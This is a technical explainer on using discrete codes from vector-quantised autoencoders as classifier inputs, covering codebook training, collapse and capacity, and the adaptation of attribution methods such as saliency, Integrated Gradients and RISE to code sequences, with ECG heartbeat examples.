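# Discrete codes from vector-quantised autoencoders and the explainability of classifiers

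## Explaining a classifier's decision, and what discrete codes are supposed to add

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed set. It receives the input as a list of features, the values that describe it (pixel brightnesses in a photograph, words in an email, voltages in a heart recording). It then computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through long chains of arithmetic on thousands or millions of learned weights. A labelled example is enough to check whether a prediction is right, but it is harder to find out why the network made it, because no single weight corresponds to a reason.

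The field of explainable AI works on this problem. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. Most of the methods they reviewed explain one prediction at a time, most often by scoring the importance of features.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what they know about flu and decide whether to rely on the model. The paper also describes a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of unseen examples, but the explanation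 of one prediction showed that it depended on words like "Posting" and "Host", which were left over from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

One proposal for getting better explanations is to give the classifier a short sequence of codes instead of raw measurements. Each code is an entry in a codebook, which is a finite, learned list of vectors. The codebook usually comes from a VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder) or a discrete VAE, networks that learn to compress a signal into codes and rebuild it from them.

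### A heartbeat, in time steps and in codes

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage that changes over time. A normal beat has a small bump called the P wave, a sharp spike called the QRS complex and a broader bump called the T wave. Cardiologists work with these shapes, but a classifier that reads the raw signal receives a sequence of a few hundred voltages. A single voltage means almost nothing by itself, because the same value can occur on the way up the spike, on the way down, and on the T wave. Le Naour, Agoua and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes*, compare a single time point to a single pixel, which nobody would try to interpret alone. The whole signal is not much easier to interpret. Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability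 of Time Series Classification*, start from the observation that people do not understand time series intuitively, as they do text and images.

Codes describe the same beat as a few recurring segments. *EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) sorts heartbeats into five classes (normal beats and several kinds of arrhythmia) and ties each code to a stretch of 25 time steps, so a recording of 200 steps would shrink to eight codes. *QECGBERT* (2026) instead cuts the signal at the edges of the waves and learns a separate codebook of 48 entries for each type of segment. An explanation based on these codes could attribute the prediction mostly to the QRS complex, which would at least put it in terms a cardiologist uses.

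### Five attribution methods

An attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. Five methods for computing these scores recur in the work on codes.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced saliency maps. The method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each input value and uses its magnitude as that value's importance. In the heartbeat example, a time step gets high importance if a tiny change in its voltage would change the arrhythmia score a lot.

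Integrated Gradients repairs a defect in that idea. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so a saliency map gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their method picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any evidence (a black image, say), moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and adds up the gradients on the way:

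$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the flat function with a baseline of 0, this gives $x$ an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, divides the input into parts that a person could recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It then makes many copies of the input with random parts removed and runs the classifier on each copy. Finally, it fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions.

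Like LIME, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) removes parts of the image at random, but it does not fit a linear model. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks and records the class score each time. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that left it visible. Neither method needs access to the classifier's internals.

Attention maps are different because they display numbers the network has already computed. Some networks, especially transformers, combine information from different positions in a weighted average, and the map shows the weights. A position with a large weight counts as important.

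Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether that last step is legitimate. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradient-based importance in text classifiers built on recurrent networks. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was about 0.37 on film reviews and near 0.1 on one newsgroup task. They could also often find a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. A simpler network that only averaged its word vectors had much higher correlations (about 0.65 on the film reviews), so the weak agreement comes partly from what the recurrent network does before it applies the weights. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how one defines the term, and that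 the alternative weights, even where they exist, do poorly on a simple diagnostic test. Attention may therefore still be useful, but a given attention map needs a further check before it can be trusted.

Three of the five methods (Integrated Gradients, LIME and RISE) need some way to represent a missing feature, which is difficult for a heartbeat. Setting the voltage to zero produces a flat line, which is itself a possible recording and normally indicates an absence of electrical activity.

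### Why codes might help

Hahn and colleagues say they tried codes because raw time series are high-dimensional, noisy and redundant. Other work adds two more arguments for codes, one about inspection and one about features that are either on or off.

The most obvious advantage is size, since eight scores are easier to take in than two hundred. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no reader can be expected to follow it, even if every weight is shown. But this advantage is not specific to learned codes. LIME already groups pixels into patches, and Marti-Perez and colleagues shorten a time series by keeping a few of its points and joining them with straight lines. They measure the fraction of points kept and the "loyalty", which is the fraction of cases in which the classifier gives the shortened series the same class as the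 original. On 28 datasets, they conclude that the shortened versions are much better for interpretation than the originals, particularly for seasonal series and series with little randomness. So if explanations improve when a classifier switches to codes, part of the improvement may come from having fewer pieces, and any sensible way of dividing up the signal would have produced that part.

Discrete codes are supposed to filter out noise. The encoder has to describe a whole segment by choosing one entry from a short list, so the small fluctuations that make one recording differ from the next drop out. *Reading Your Heart* (2025) uses this effect deliberately by mapping similar heartbeats from different people to the same entry in a shared "vocabulary", which is meant to remove differences between bodies and keep the form of the beat. However, these codebooks learn by rebuilding the signal,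 and a faint notch in a wave may add almost nothing to the reconstruction error but matter a great deal to the diagnosis. If the codebook drops the notch, the classifier can't use it and explanations of the classifier's decision won't include it.

A finite vocabulary is also small enough to inspect. With 48 codes, a person can find the training segments that produced each one and look for what they share. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) do this with language models in *Codebook Features*. If a code is active mainly around "candle", "matches" and "lighters", it probably has something to do with fire. Le Naour and colleagues set stricter requirements. They want a small alphabet common to the whole series (32 symbols, for example), with symbols that stay in temporal order and trace back to a definite stretch of signal. The same pattern should get the same symbol wherever it occurs, a decoder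 should be able to draw any part of the sequence, and the coarseness of the description should be adjustable. They had to modify the VQ-VAE design to meet all these requirements, which suggests that a finite codebook is not necessarily readable.

The on-or-off argument is the most interesting of the four, and the one that really depends on discreteness. Tamkin and colleagues observe that in an ordinary network no feature is ever truly off. If a feature has the value 0.52, it is unclear whether the feature is present, and whether a higher value would mean more of it or more confidence that it is there. Small values that look negligible can still carry information to later layers. A code avoids these ambiguities because the encoder either selects it or doesn't, and an unselected code contributes nothing.

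Tamkin and colleagues also list what could go wrong. A network might express one concept through a combination of codes, or pack several concepts into a single code. Many quantities, such as the height of a QRS spike, vary by degree, which an on-or-off code cannot express directly, so the network would have to use several codes for different heights. They also note that adding codes changes the network, usually with a small loss of performance, so the explanation describes the new network and provides little information about the old one. The same is true when a hospital replaces its raw-signal classifier with one that takes codes as input.

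### Six claims inside "easier to explain"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers call models interpretable without specifying what they mean, and that the word covers several notions that don't always overlap. Nauta and colleagues later split explanation quality into twelve properties. They also found that, of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020, one in three evaluated it only with hand-picked examples and one in five included a study with users. The statement "codes make classifiers easier to explain" has the vagueness Lipton described. It combines at least six claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

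1. Different explanation methods agree more when the features are codes. This would be worth having. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, and 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. What bothered them was a mismatch in the top features, in their order or in their sign; 24 of the 25 thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable anyway.

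2. The explanations are more faithful, meaning that the features they highlight are the ones the classifier used. Petsiuk and colleagues test this by deletion: remove features in order of attributed importance and see how fast the class score falls. Human judgement is no substitute, because a classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them, and an explanation that highlights the grass is then correct however odd it looks.

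3. The explanations survive small changes to the input. Two recordings of the same heartbeat with slightly different noise should get nearly the same attributions.

4. The explanations survive retraining. If someone trains the same classifier again from a different random starting point and it performs equally well, the attributions for a given heartbeat should not move to another part of the signal.

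5. A single code has a meaning. Every segment that maps to code 31 should show the same recognisable pattern.

6. People understand the result. Only people can settle this one, preferably by doing a task with the explanation in front of them. Asking which explanation they like is weaker evidence, since several researchers whom Nauta and colleagues cite warn that user studies favour simple explanations that match expectations over ones that reflect the model.

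The first four claims are about attributions, and a computer can test them even if no one knows what the codes stand for. Hahn and colleagues test agreement, deletion and retraining on heartbeat, welding and machining data. The last two claims are about the codes.

Support for one claim is poor evidence for the next. Two methods can agree and both be wrong, especially when they share a mechanism, as LIME and RISE do. They can also agree by chance, which is more likely when there are fewer features to choose from. Krishna and colleagues propose, among other measures, the share of top features that two explanations have in common. The top five features of two random explanations would overlap by 2.5% on average among 200 time steps, but by 62.5% among eight codes.

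A bigger problem is that even a reliable attribution may identify a code with no recognisable meaning. Suppose every method attributes an arrhythmia prediction to code 31 in the fourth position, the deletion test confirms this, and five retrained models give the same answer. If the segments behind code 31 have nothing visible in common, the cardiologist has learned where in the recording to look but not what to look for. This is a realistic outcome, since *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent theme in most of the codes of a game-playing agent.

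## How an input becomes a sequence of codes

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced the VQ-VAE in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* as a model for compressing and generating images, speech and video. Its encoder, codebook and decoder are trained together. Later work uses the codes for classification. Hahn and colleagues, for instance, train the VQ-VAE first and then train a classifier on its codes.

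### Encoder, codebook, decoder

The encoder is a neural network that turns the signal into a short list of vectors. For the 200-step heartbeat recording, it outputs eight. Each vector $z_e$ is a point in some space, and the codebook is a set of $K$ points $e_1, \dots, e_K$ in the same space. The model measures the distance from $z_e$ to every code and keeps the nearest one:

$$k = \arg\min_j \|z_e - e_j\|_2, \qquad z_q = e_k$$

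The decoder rebuilds the signal from $z_q$ instead of $z_e$. Everything after the codebook depends only on the index $k$, so the codebook acts as a discrete bottleneck.

Suppose the codebook has just two codes, $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, and the encoder outputs $(0.8, 0.1)$. The squared distance to $(0, 0)$ is $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.65$, and the squared distance to $(2, 0)$ is $1.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.45$, so the model picks $(0, 0)$. An encoder output of $(-0.5, 0.3)$ would have given the same code, so the decoder receives the same input for both. The boundary between the codes is the line where the first coordinate equals 1, and a tiny change in the signal can switch the code of an output near that line.

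### Training through a step without a gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The nearest-code step breaks this procedure. If the encoder output moves from $(0.8, 0.1)$ to $(0.81, 0.1)$, the decoder still receives $(0, 0)$ and the reconstruction stays the same. The derivative is zero, so the encoder would learn nothing from the reconstruction error.

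Van den Oord and colleagues get around this with the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output, as if the lookup had not happened. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, write it as one line:

$$z_q = z_e + \text{sg}[e_k - z_e]$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves its argument unchanged in the forward pass, when the network computes its output, but treats it as a constant in the backward pass, when the network computes gradients. In the forward pass, the two copies of $z_e$ cancel and leave $e_k$. In the backward pass, only the first $z_e$ contributes to the gradient, with a derivative of 1. If moving the decoder's input to the right would improve the reconstruction, training moves the encoder's output to the right, and after enough steps that output may enter the region assigned to $(2, 0)$.

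The copied gradient is only an approximation, since the training program computes it at the point $(0, 0)$ and applies it at $(0.8, 0.1)$. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, show that for a smooth decoder loss the squared error in the gradient is at most of the order of $\|z_e - z_q\|^2$. Codes close to the encoder's outputs therefore make both the gradient and the reconstruction more accurate.

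With squared error for the reconstruction, the full loss for one code is

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \|\text{sg}[z_e] - e_k\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|z_e - \text{sg}[e_k]\|_2^2$$

The reconstruction term compares the signal $x$ with the decoder's version $\hat{x}$. It trains the decoder and the encoder, but the codes get no gradient from it because the straight-through estimator bypasses them. The codebook term trains the codes by moving the chosen code towards the encoder output. The commitment term moves the encoder output towards the chosen code, so that the outputs do not keep growing faster than the codes can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made little difference.

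In the worked example, the codebook term is 0.65 and the commitment term is $0.25 \times 0.65 = 0.1625$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the codebook term moves the code $(0, 0)$ to $(0.16, 0.02)$. The code $(2, 0)$ does not move, because the loss involves only the chosen code.

### The discrete VAE and SAX

The encoder of a discrete VAE outputs $K$ probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ for each stretch of signal, and the model draws a code from them. One way to draw it is to add random noise $g_k$ from a Gumbel distribution to each $\log \pi_k$ and take the largest result. Taking the largest has no useful derivative either, so the Gumbel-Softmax method replaces it with a weighted mixture of codes:

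$$y_k = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_k + g_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the mixture is to a single code. If three codes have noisy scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first code more than 0.999. Training usually starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. The gradients are steady but biased at first, and become noisier and less biased as the temperature falls.

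A mixture can carry more information than a single code. Van den Oord and colleagues tried training from scratch with a related soft-to-hard scheme and found that the decoder always learned to invert the mixing, so no quantisation took place. *Discrete Latent Variable Representations for Low-Resource Text Classification* (Jin, Wiseman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a straight-through variant in which the decoder receives one sampled code and the softmax supplies only the gradient.

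The discrete VAE also has a loss term that pulls the probabilities towards a fixed distribution, typically one that makes all codes equally likely. In a VQ-VAE this term is the constant $\log K$, so training can ignore it. Jin and colleagues trained a categorical VAE, a discrete VAE for text, in which this term made the probabilities uniform for every input, so the codes carried no information about the text. They fixed this by penalising only deviation above a set amount.

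SAX (Symbolic Aggregate approXimation) converts a time series into letters without a neural network or training. It rescales the series, cuts it into equal segments and assigns each segment a letter based on its average. The cut-offs between letters divide a bell curve into equally probable slices. With four letters, they lie at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67, so segment averages of −1.2, 0.3 and 0.9 become a, c and d.

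*TransPL* (2025) argues that such a predefined scheme may miss patterns specific to the data. SAX gives the same letter to a steady rise and a steady fall with the same average, so it does miss shape. But this crudeness makes it a good control. Hahn and colleagues include it alongside the VQ-VAE and the discrete VAE. If explanations improve just as much with SAX letters, the improvement can't come from the learned codebook.

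### How much a sequence of codes can carry

A choice among $K$ codes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, however many dimensions the code vectors have. For a sequence of $T$ codes the limit is

$$R = T \log_2 K$$

Eight codes from a codebook of 512 carry at most $8 \times 9 = 72$ bits. The 200 voltages they replace would take 3,200 bits at 16 bits each. Van den Oord and colleagues reduced colour photographs from 393,216 bits to 9,216, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. They also encoded whole frames from a 3D game environment as three codes each, or 27 bits. The reconstructions largely kept the room layout and nearby walls, and the decoder filled in the texture.

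Seventy-two bits is far more than the roughly 2.3 bits needed to identify one of five heartbeat classes. If accuracy drops when the classifier takes codes as input, the bottleneck probably has enough capacity for the class but is filled with other information.

Fang and colleagues point out that doubling the number of codes per input, $T$, adds as many bits as squaring the codebook size, $K$. For someone reading an explanation, however, doubling $T$ means looking at 16 scores instead of eight, while squaring $K$ means a vocabulary of 262,144 codes instead of 512.

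The formula holds only if the classifier receives nothing but the codes. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Abstracted Shapes as Tokens*, describe a time series with 64 codes from a codebook of 512, which would be 576 bits. However, they attach four real numbers to each code, giving the offset, scale, starting point and length of the shape. A classifier that receives these numbers along with the codes does not have a strictly discrete bottleneck. A classifier that receives only their other representation, a count of how often each code occurs, does have one.

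### Codebook collapse

In the two-code example, the encoder must output a first coordinate above 1 to select $(2, 0)$. If all its early outputs lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, $(2, 0)$ is never the nearest code. Only chosen codes move, so it stays where it is and may remain unused throughout training. Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020) observed this sensitivity to the starting point in practice in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models*. When the code vectors are longer than the encoder's outputs, nearly all outputs go to the shortest code.

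A code that starts well can still fall out of use later. Lu and colleagues attribute this to drift in the encoder. Every update to the encoder's weights shifts its outputs for all inputs, but only the codes chosen in the current batch move with them. The outputs that used to select a neglected code can end up closer to another code, and then the neglected code gets no more updates. Larger batches help because more codes move at each step. *NSVQ* (2026) gives the same explanation. Its method replaces unused codes while the encoder is still drifting, and later freezes the encoder.

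This failure, called codebook collapse, is worst in large codebooks. When Fang and colleagues gave plain vector quantisation 65,536 codes, it used 0.2% of them, or about 130. Strong compression also makes the collapse worse. In *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?*, Bubeck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained VQGAN, a VQ-VAE with additional losses for sharper images, on medical images. Its codebook use fell from 79% to 1.2% as they raised the compression factor from 4 to 16. For ECG data, *HeartcareGPT* (2025) reports that enlarging the codebook lowers the share of codes in use, while a small codebook is too coarse to capture the signs of disease.

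The most common remedy replaces the codebook term with a moving average of the encoder outputs assigned to each code. In its simplest form the update is

$$e_k \leftarrow \gamma\, e_k + (1 - \gamma)\, z_e$$

With the usual $\gamma = 0.99$, the code $(0, 0)$ in the example would move to $(0.008, 0.001)$. The full version keeps a running count for each code and divides by it. Łańcucki and colleagues prove that the simple form is equivalent to the original codebook term with a different learning rate, so it does not help a code that starts in the wrong place. *QECGBERT* therefore combines moving averages with periodic restarts of dead codes.

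A simple restart overwrites a rarely used code with a random encoder output from the current batch. Łańcucki and colleagues rebuild the whole codebook several times early in training, each time by clustering a sample of recent encoder outputs. Wen and colleagues add a loss term that rewards even use of the codes. SimVQ, one of the methods Lu and colleagues review, passes all the codes through one shared linear transformation, so a single update moves every code.

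### Vector, product and scalar quantisation

These remedies all keep the nearest-code lookup of vector quantisation. Product quantisation splits each encoder output into parts and gives each part its own small codebook. Two codebooks of 256 entries each provide 65,536 combinations while storing only 512 vectors. Scalar quantisation splits the output into single coordinates and rounds each one separately. The most extreme version keeps only the sign of each coordinate, so 16 coordinates give 65,536 codes.

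Fang and colleagues compared vector, product and scalar quantisation on photographs, using the same frozen encoder, the same number of codes per image and 65,536 possible values per code. The best vector method had a mean squared quantisation error of 0.201, against 0.209 for product and 0.231 for scalar quantisation. Ideal quantisers must follow this order, because any scalar grid is also a product codebook and any product codebook is also a vector codebook. Earlier comparisons often found the opposite because the vector codebooks had collapsed, leaving many entries unused. The newest training methods use more than 99% of the entries.

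High codebook use is a poor target in itself, though. Across the 13 methods in that comparison, a standard measure of reconstruction quality, which is lower for better reconstructions, had a rank correlation of 0.996 with quantisation error but only −0.54 with codebook use. Several product and scalar methods used every code and still had larger quantisation errors than the best vector methods.

The choice also changes what counts as a code in an explanation. With product quantisation, a person has only 512 entries to inspect, but each describes only part of a vector, and the classifier may depend on particular pairs of entries.

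### Trained to rebuild the signal

None of the losses so far contains a class label, so a codebook can drop a faint notch that decides the diagnosis. Dropping the notch adds very little squared error. Leaving out a notch 0.1 units deep over three time steps adds 0.03, while drawing the QRS spike 0.3 units too low over five time steps adds $5 \times 0.09 = 0.45$. Training will therefore favour extra codes for different spike heights, even if the height is medically irrelevant.

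For example, when van den Oord and colleagues rebuilt speech recordings from their codes, the words survived but the prosody (the rhythm and intonation) changed. Such codes are fine for transcription but poorly suited to detecting emotion. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared both kinds of input in language models. Continuous features worked better on most tasks, including emotion recognition, while discrete codes worked better for recognising phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. Those codes came from clustering the features of a pretrained speech model, so the result is only indirect evidence about VQ-VAEs.

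A low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a codebook suits a classifier. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025), a benchmark of many audio codebooks, reports a clear trade-off between accurate reconstruction and performance on later tasks.

### What classification loses

In an early comparison on text, Jin and colleagues trained encoders on unlabelled documents, froze them, and trained small classifiers on the codes, using between 200 labelled examples and the full training set. One of their models turns a sentence about a 1986 Australian film into the codes 90, 114, 30 and 111. They compared their discrete models with VAMPIRE, a text VAE with real-valued features. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the best of four discrete variants shown in each case.

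| Dataset | Labels | VAMPIRE (continuous) | Best discrete codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 classes) | 200 | 82.2 | 84.6 |
| | 2,500 | 86.4 | 86.3 |
| | all | 91.0 | 87.5 |
| DBPedia (14 classes) | 200 | 89.1 | 91.8 |
| | 2,500 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| | all | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Yelp (5 classes) | 200 | 41.4 | 48.5 |
| | 2,500 | 52.5 | 53.0 |
| | all | 60.3 | 55.0 |

Using codes improved the classifier when labels were scarce but made it worse when they were plentiful. A plausible explanation is that the bottleneck removes detail that a classifier would overfit with 200 examples but could use with 100,000. However, VAMPIRE differs from the discrete models in other ways besides its continuous features, and taking the best of four variants slightly favours the codes.

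The study also compared three ways of learning the codes: a VQ-VAE, a categorical VAE and "hard EM". Hard EM alternates between adjusting the encoder and adjusting the decoder, and trains the decoder on the encoder's most probable codes, without sampling. With 200 labels on AG News, one code sequence per document and the learned code vectors as input, the VQ-VAE scored 83.0% on development data, the categorical VAE 85.4% and hard EM 85.6%. Jin and colleagues then gave the classifier only the code numbers and let it learn new vectors for them. The VQ-VAE's score fell to 76.8%, the categorical VAE's to 82.8% and hard EM's to 84.6%. Much of the usefulness of the VQ-VAE's codes apparently came from the relative positions of their vectors, which the code numbers don't preserve.

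Some later comparisons are hard to interpret because the classifier changes along with the features. *Towards Leveraging Sequential Structure in Animal Vocalizations* (2025) reports that classification performance on animal calls was about 26–39% lower with vector-quantised codes than with continuous features. However, it used a nearest-neighbour method based on edit distance for the codes and a trained linear classifier for the continuous features.

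Bubeck and colleagues isolated the quantisation step much better. They took frozen encoders trained on 12 medical image datasets and fitted one linear classifier to the vectors just before quantisation and another to the vectors just after. For every method with an explicit codebook, the difference in performance was indistinguishable from zero. The two methods that keep only the sign of each vector component lost about 0.02 to 0.05 on each dataset's main score, such as accuracy.

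*EMG Tokenization Preserves Movement Information at a Fraction of the Bitrate* (Sîmpetru, Olamazadeh and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to predict hand position from muscle signals, a regression task rather than classification. Replacing an encoder's continuous output with one of 1,024 learned codes increased the mean error by 0.45 mm (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.82). The reference positions were accurate only to about 3 mm.

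Both designs may underestimate how much is lost by using a codebook. The continuous vectors come from an encoder trained with a codebook, and the commitment term had already pulled them towards the codes. Anything the encoder discarded because of the codebook is therefore missing from both the continuous vectors and the codes.

Łańcucki and colleagues trained a separate speech recognition network without the bottleneck, which got 11.6% of phonemes wrong on development data. Adding a plain VQ bottleneck raised the error to 16.9%, and the network used the equivalent of only 16 equally frequent codes. When they also rescaled the encoder outputs, raised the learning rate for the codes and repeatedly rebuilt the codebook, the network used the equivalent of 574 codes and the error fell to 9.8%, below that of the network without a bottleneck. They had switched off the usual protections against overfitting,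 which left more room for the bottleneck to reduce the error. Their codes also had the advantage of being trained on phoneme labels from the start, whereas those of Hahn and colleagues were trained for reconstruction.

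## How importance is assigned to codes instead of raw inputs

A classifier that takes codes as input does not meet two conditions that attribution methods for raw signals rely on. These methods assume that a small change in the input can change the class score, and most of them also need a value that stands for a missing feature.

A slight change in one voltage almost never changes the code, so the derivative that a saliency map displays is zero nearly everywhere, even if the classifier depends heavily on the signal. The straight-through estimator lets gradients pass through the codebook lookup during training, but *StableVQ* (2026) describes the estimator's gradient as only an approximation. An attribution computed with that gradient would describe a model without a codebook.

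The code numbers are no better as a starting point for attribution, because they are only labels and code 31 is not "more" than code 30. Language models have the same problem with words. *Typhoon* (2023), a paper on training such models, points out that they look up a vector for each word by its number, and that this lookup has no derivative with respect to the number. The model's output does have a derivative with respect to the vector, so attribution can start there.

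A value that represents "missing" is also harder to find. Code number 0 is a codebook entry like any other, and a vector of zeros may be a code too. In the two-code example above, $(0, 0)$ was one of the codes, so setting a segment's vector to zero would have replaced the segment with a particular waveform.

Hahn and colleagues adapt saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and RISE to codes. They use LIME and attention maps unchanged, because both already work on discrete tokens.

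### Saliency on a code's vector

The classifier reads each code as a vector of $d$ numbers, called its embedding. Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$ and $S_c(z)$ the score of class $c$ for the code sequence $z$. The saliency of position $i$ is the sum of the absolute gradients over the embedding:

$$s_i = |g_{i,1}| + |g_{i,2}| + \dots + |g_{i,d}|, \qquad g_{i,j} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e_{i,j}}$$

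Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling, but it also removes the sign, so a code with a high score can count either for or against the class.

The formula comes from work on text, where *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies the same sum to words. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists other ways to turn a vector of gradients into one number: the sum of squares, the plain signed sum, and the dot product of the gradient with the embedding. In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) average the gradients over several noisy copies of the input, then take the largest absolute value in the resulting vector. Their classifier reads a 16 × 16 grid of VQGAN codes and assigns the image to one of 1,000 classes.

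These choices can change which code ranks highest. Suppose the gradient is $(0.2, 0.1)$ at one position and $(0.2, -0.2)$ at another. The second position scores higher by the sum of absolute values (0.4 versus 0.3), the first scores higher by the signed sum (0.3 versus 0), and the two tie by the largest absolute value (0.2).

### The "unknown" token

Hahn and colleagues add an "unknown" token embedding to the classifier's input to represent a missing code. They took the idea from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. While training the classifier, they replace each code with the unknown token with a probability of 0.1 or 0.15. This teaches the classifier to make predictions when codes are missing, and it trains the unknown token's embedding to represent them.

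Integrated Gradients uses a sequence made up entirely of unknown tokens as its baseline. If $e'$ is the unknown token's embedding, the method moves from $e'$ to the real embedding in $m$ steps and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e') \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S_c(z^{(\alpha)})}{\partial z_i^{(\alpha)}}, \qquad z_i^{(\alpha)} = e' + \frac{\alpha}{m}(e_i - e')$$

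The dot product turns the vector into a single signed number. The attributions sum to the real sequence's score minus the all-unknown sequence's score if all positions move together, as in the original method, and the steps are small enough.

RISE replaces random sets of codes with the unknown token. A mask $M$ has a 1 for every position it keeps and a 0 for every position it replaces. The importance of position $i$ is

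$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} P(c \mid z \odot M)\, M_i$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of masks and $P(c \mid z \odot M)$ is the probability of the class after the replacement. Only masks that keep position $i$ add to its score.

Researchers who work with text often use a simpler baseline. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) calls a vector of zeros common practice for Integrated Gradients. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) represents missing words differently depending on the method. It uses zeros for Integrated Gradients, BERT's mask token when testing the effect of removing a single word, and deletion from the sentence for LIME. Deleting codes from a heartbeat would shift every later code to an earlier position.

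A trained unknown token is a better baseline than zeros because the classifier's training includes it, but very few training sequences contain many unknown tokens. With eight codes and a replacement probability of 0.15, a training sequence contains 1.2 unknown tokens on average. Half or more of the codes are unknown in only about 2% of sequences, and all eight are unknown in one out of 3.9 million. The ECG dataset has 87,000 training heartbeats, so the all-unknown sequence used as the baseline for Integrated Gradients would appear about once in 45 passes through the data. The points between the baseline and the real sequence never appear in training, because the classifier only receives whole codes or whole unknown tokens. The attributions therefore depend on scores that the classifier extrapolates at those points.

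The token also means that a code is hidden, not that it is absent. A classifier trained to predict the right class when some codes are hidden learns to rely on the remaining codes and on how common each class is. In the ECG data, 83% of heartbeats are normal and 7% belong to one of the arrhythmia classes. If the classifier gives the all-unknown sequence these same probabilities, the attributions can sum to at most 0.17 for a normal prediction, but up to 0.93 for a prediction of that arrhythmia class. Small attributions for a normal heartbeat would therefore not mean that the classifier had ignored its codes.

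### An example with four codes

In a simple example, the encoder turns a recording of 100 time steps into the codes 7, 31, 31, 7. Code 7 has the embedding $(2, 1)$, code 31 has $(2, 2)$ and the unknown token has $(1, 1)$. The classifier multiplies each embedding by a pair of weights for its position, sums the results and adds 0.1. For simplicity, this total is used as the probability of arrhythmia. It is 0.7 for the real sequence and 0.4 for four unknown tokens.

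Because this classifier is linear, the gradient at each position is simply its pair of weights. The RISE scores use all 16 possible masks.

| Position | Code | Gradient | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 31 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 31 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.275 |
| 4 | 7 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.250 |

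For position 2, the embedding differs from the unknown token by $(1, 1)$, so Integrated Gradients gives $0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.3$. The four attributions sum to 0.3, which is the difference between 0.7 and 0.4. Code 7 counts for arrhythmia at position 1 and against it at position 4, so each score applies to a code at a particular position, not to the code in general. Saliency gives positions 1 and 4 the same score of 0.1.

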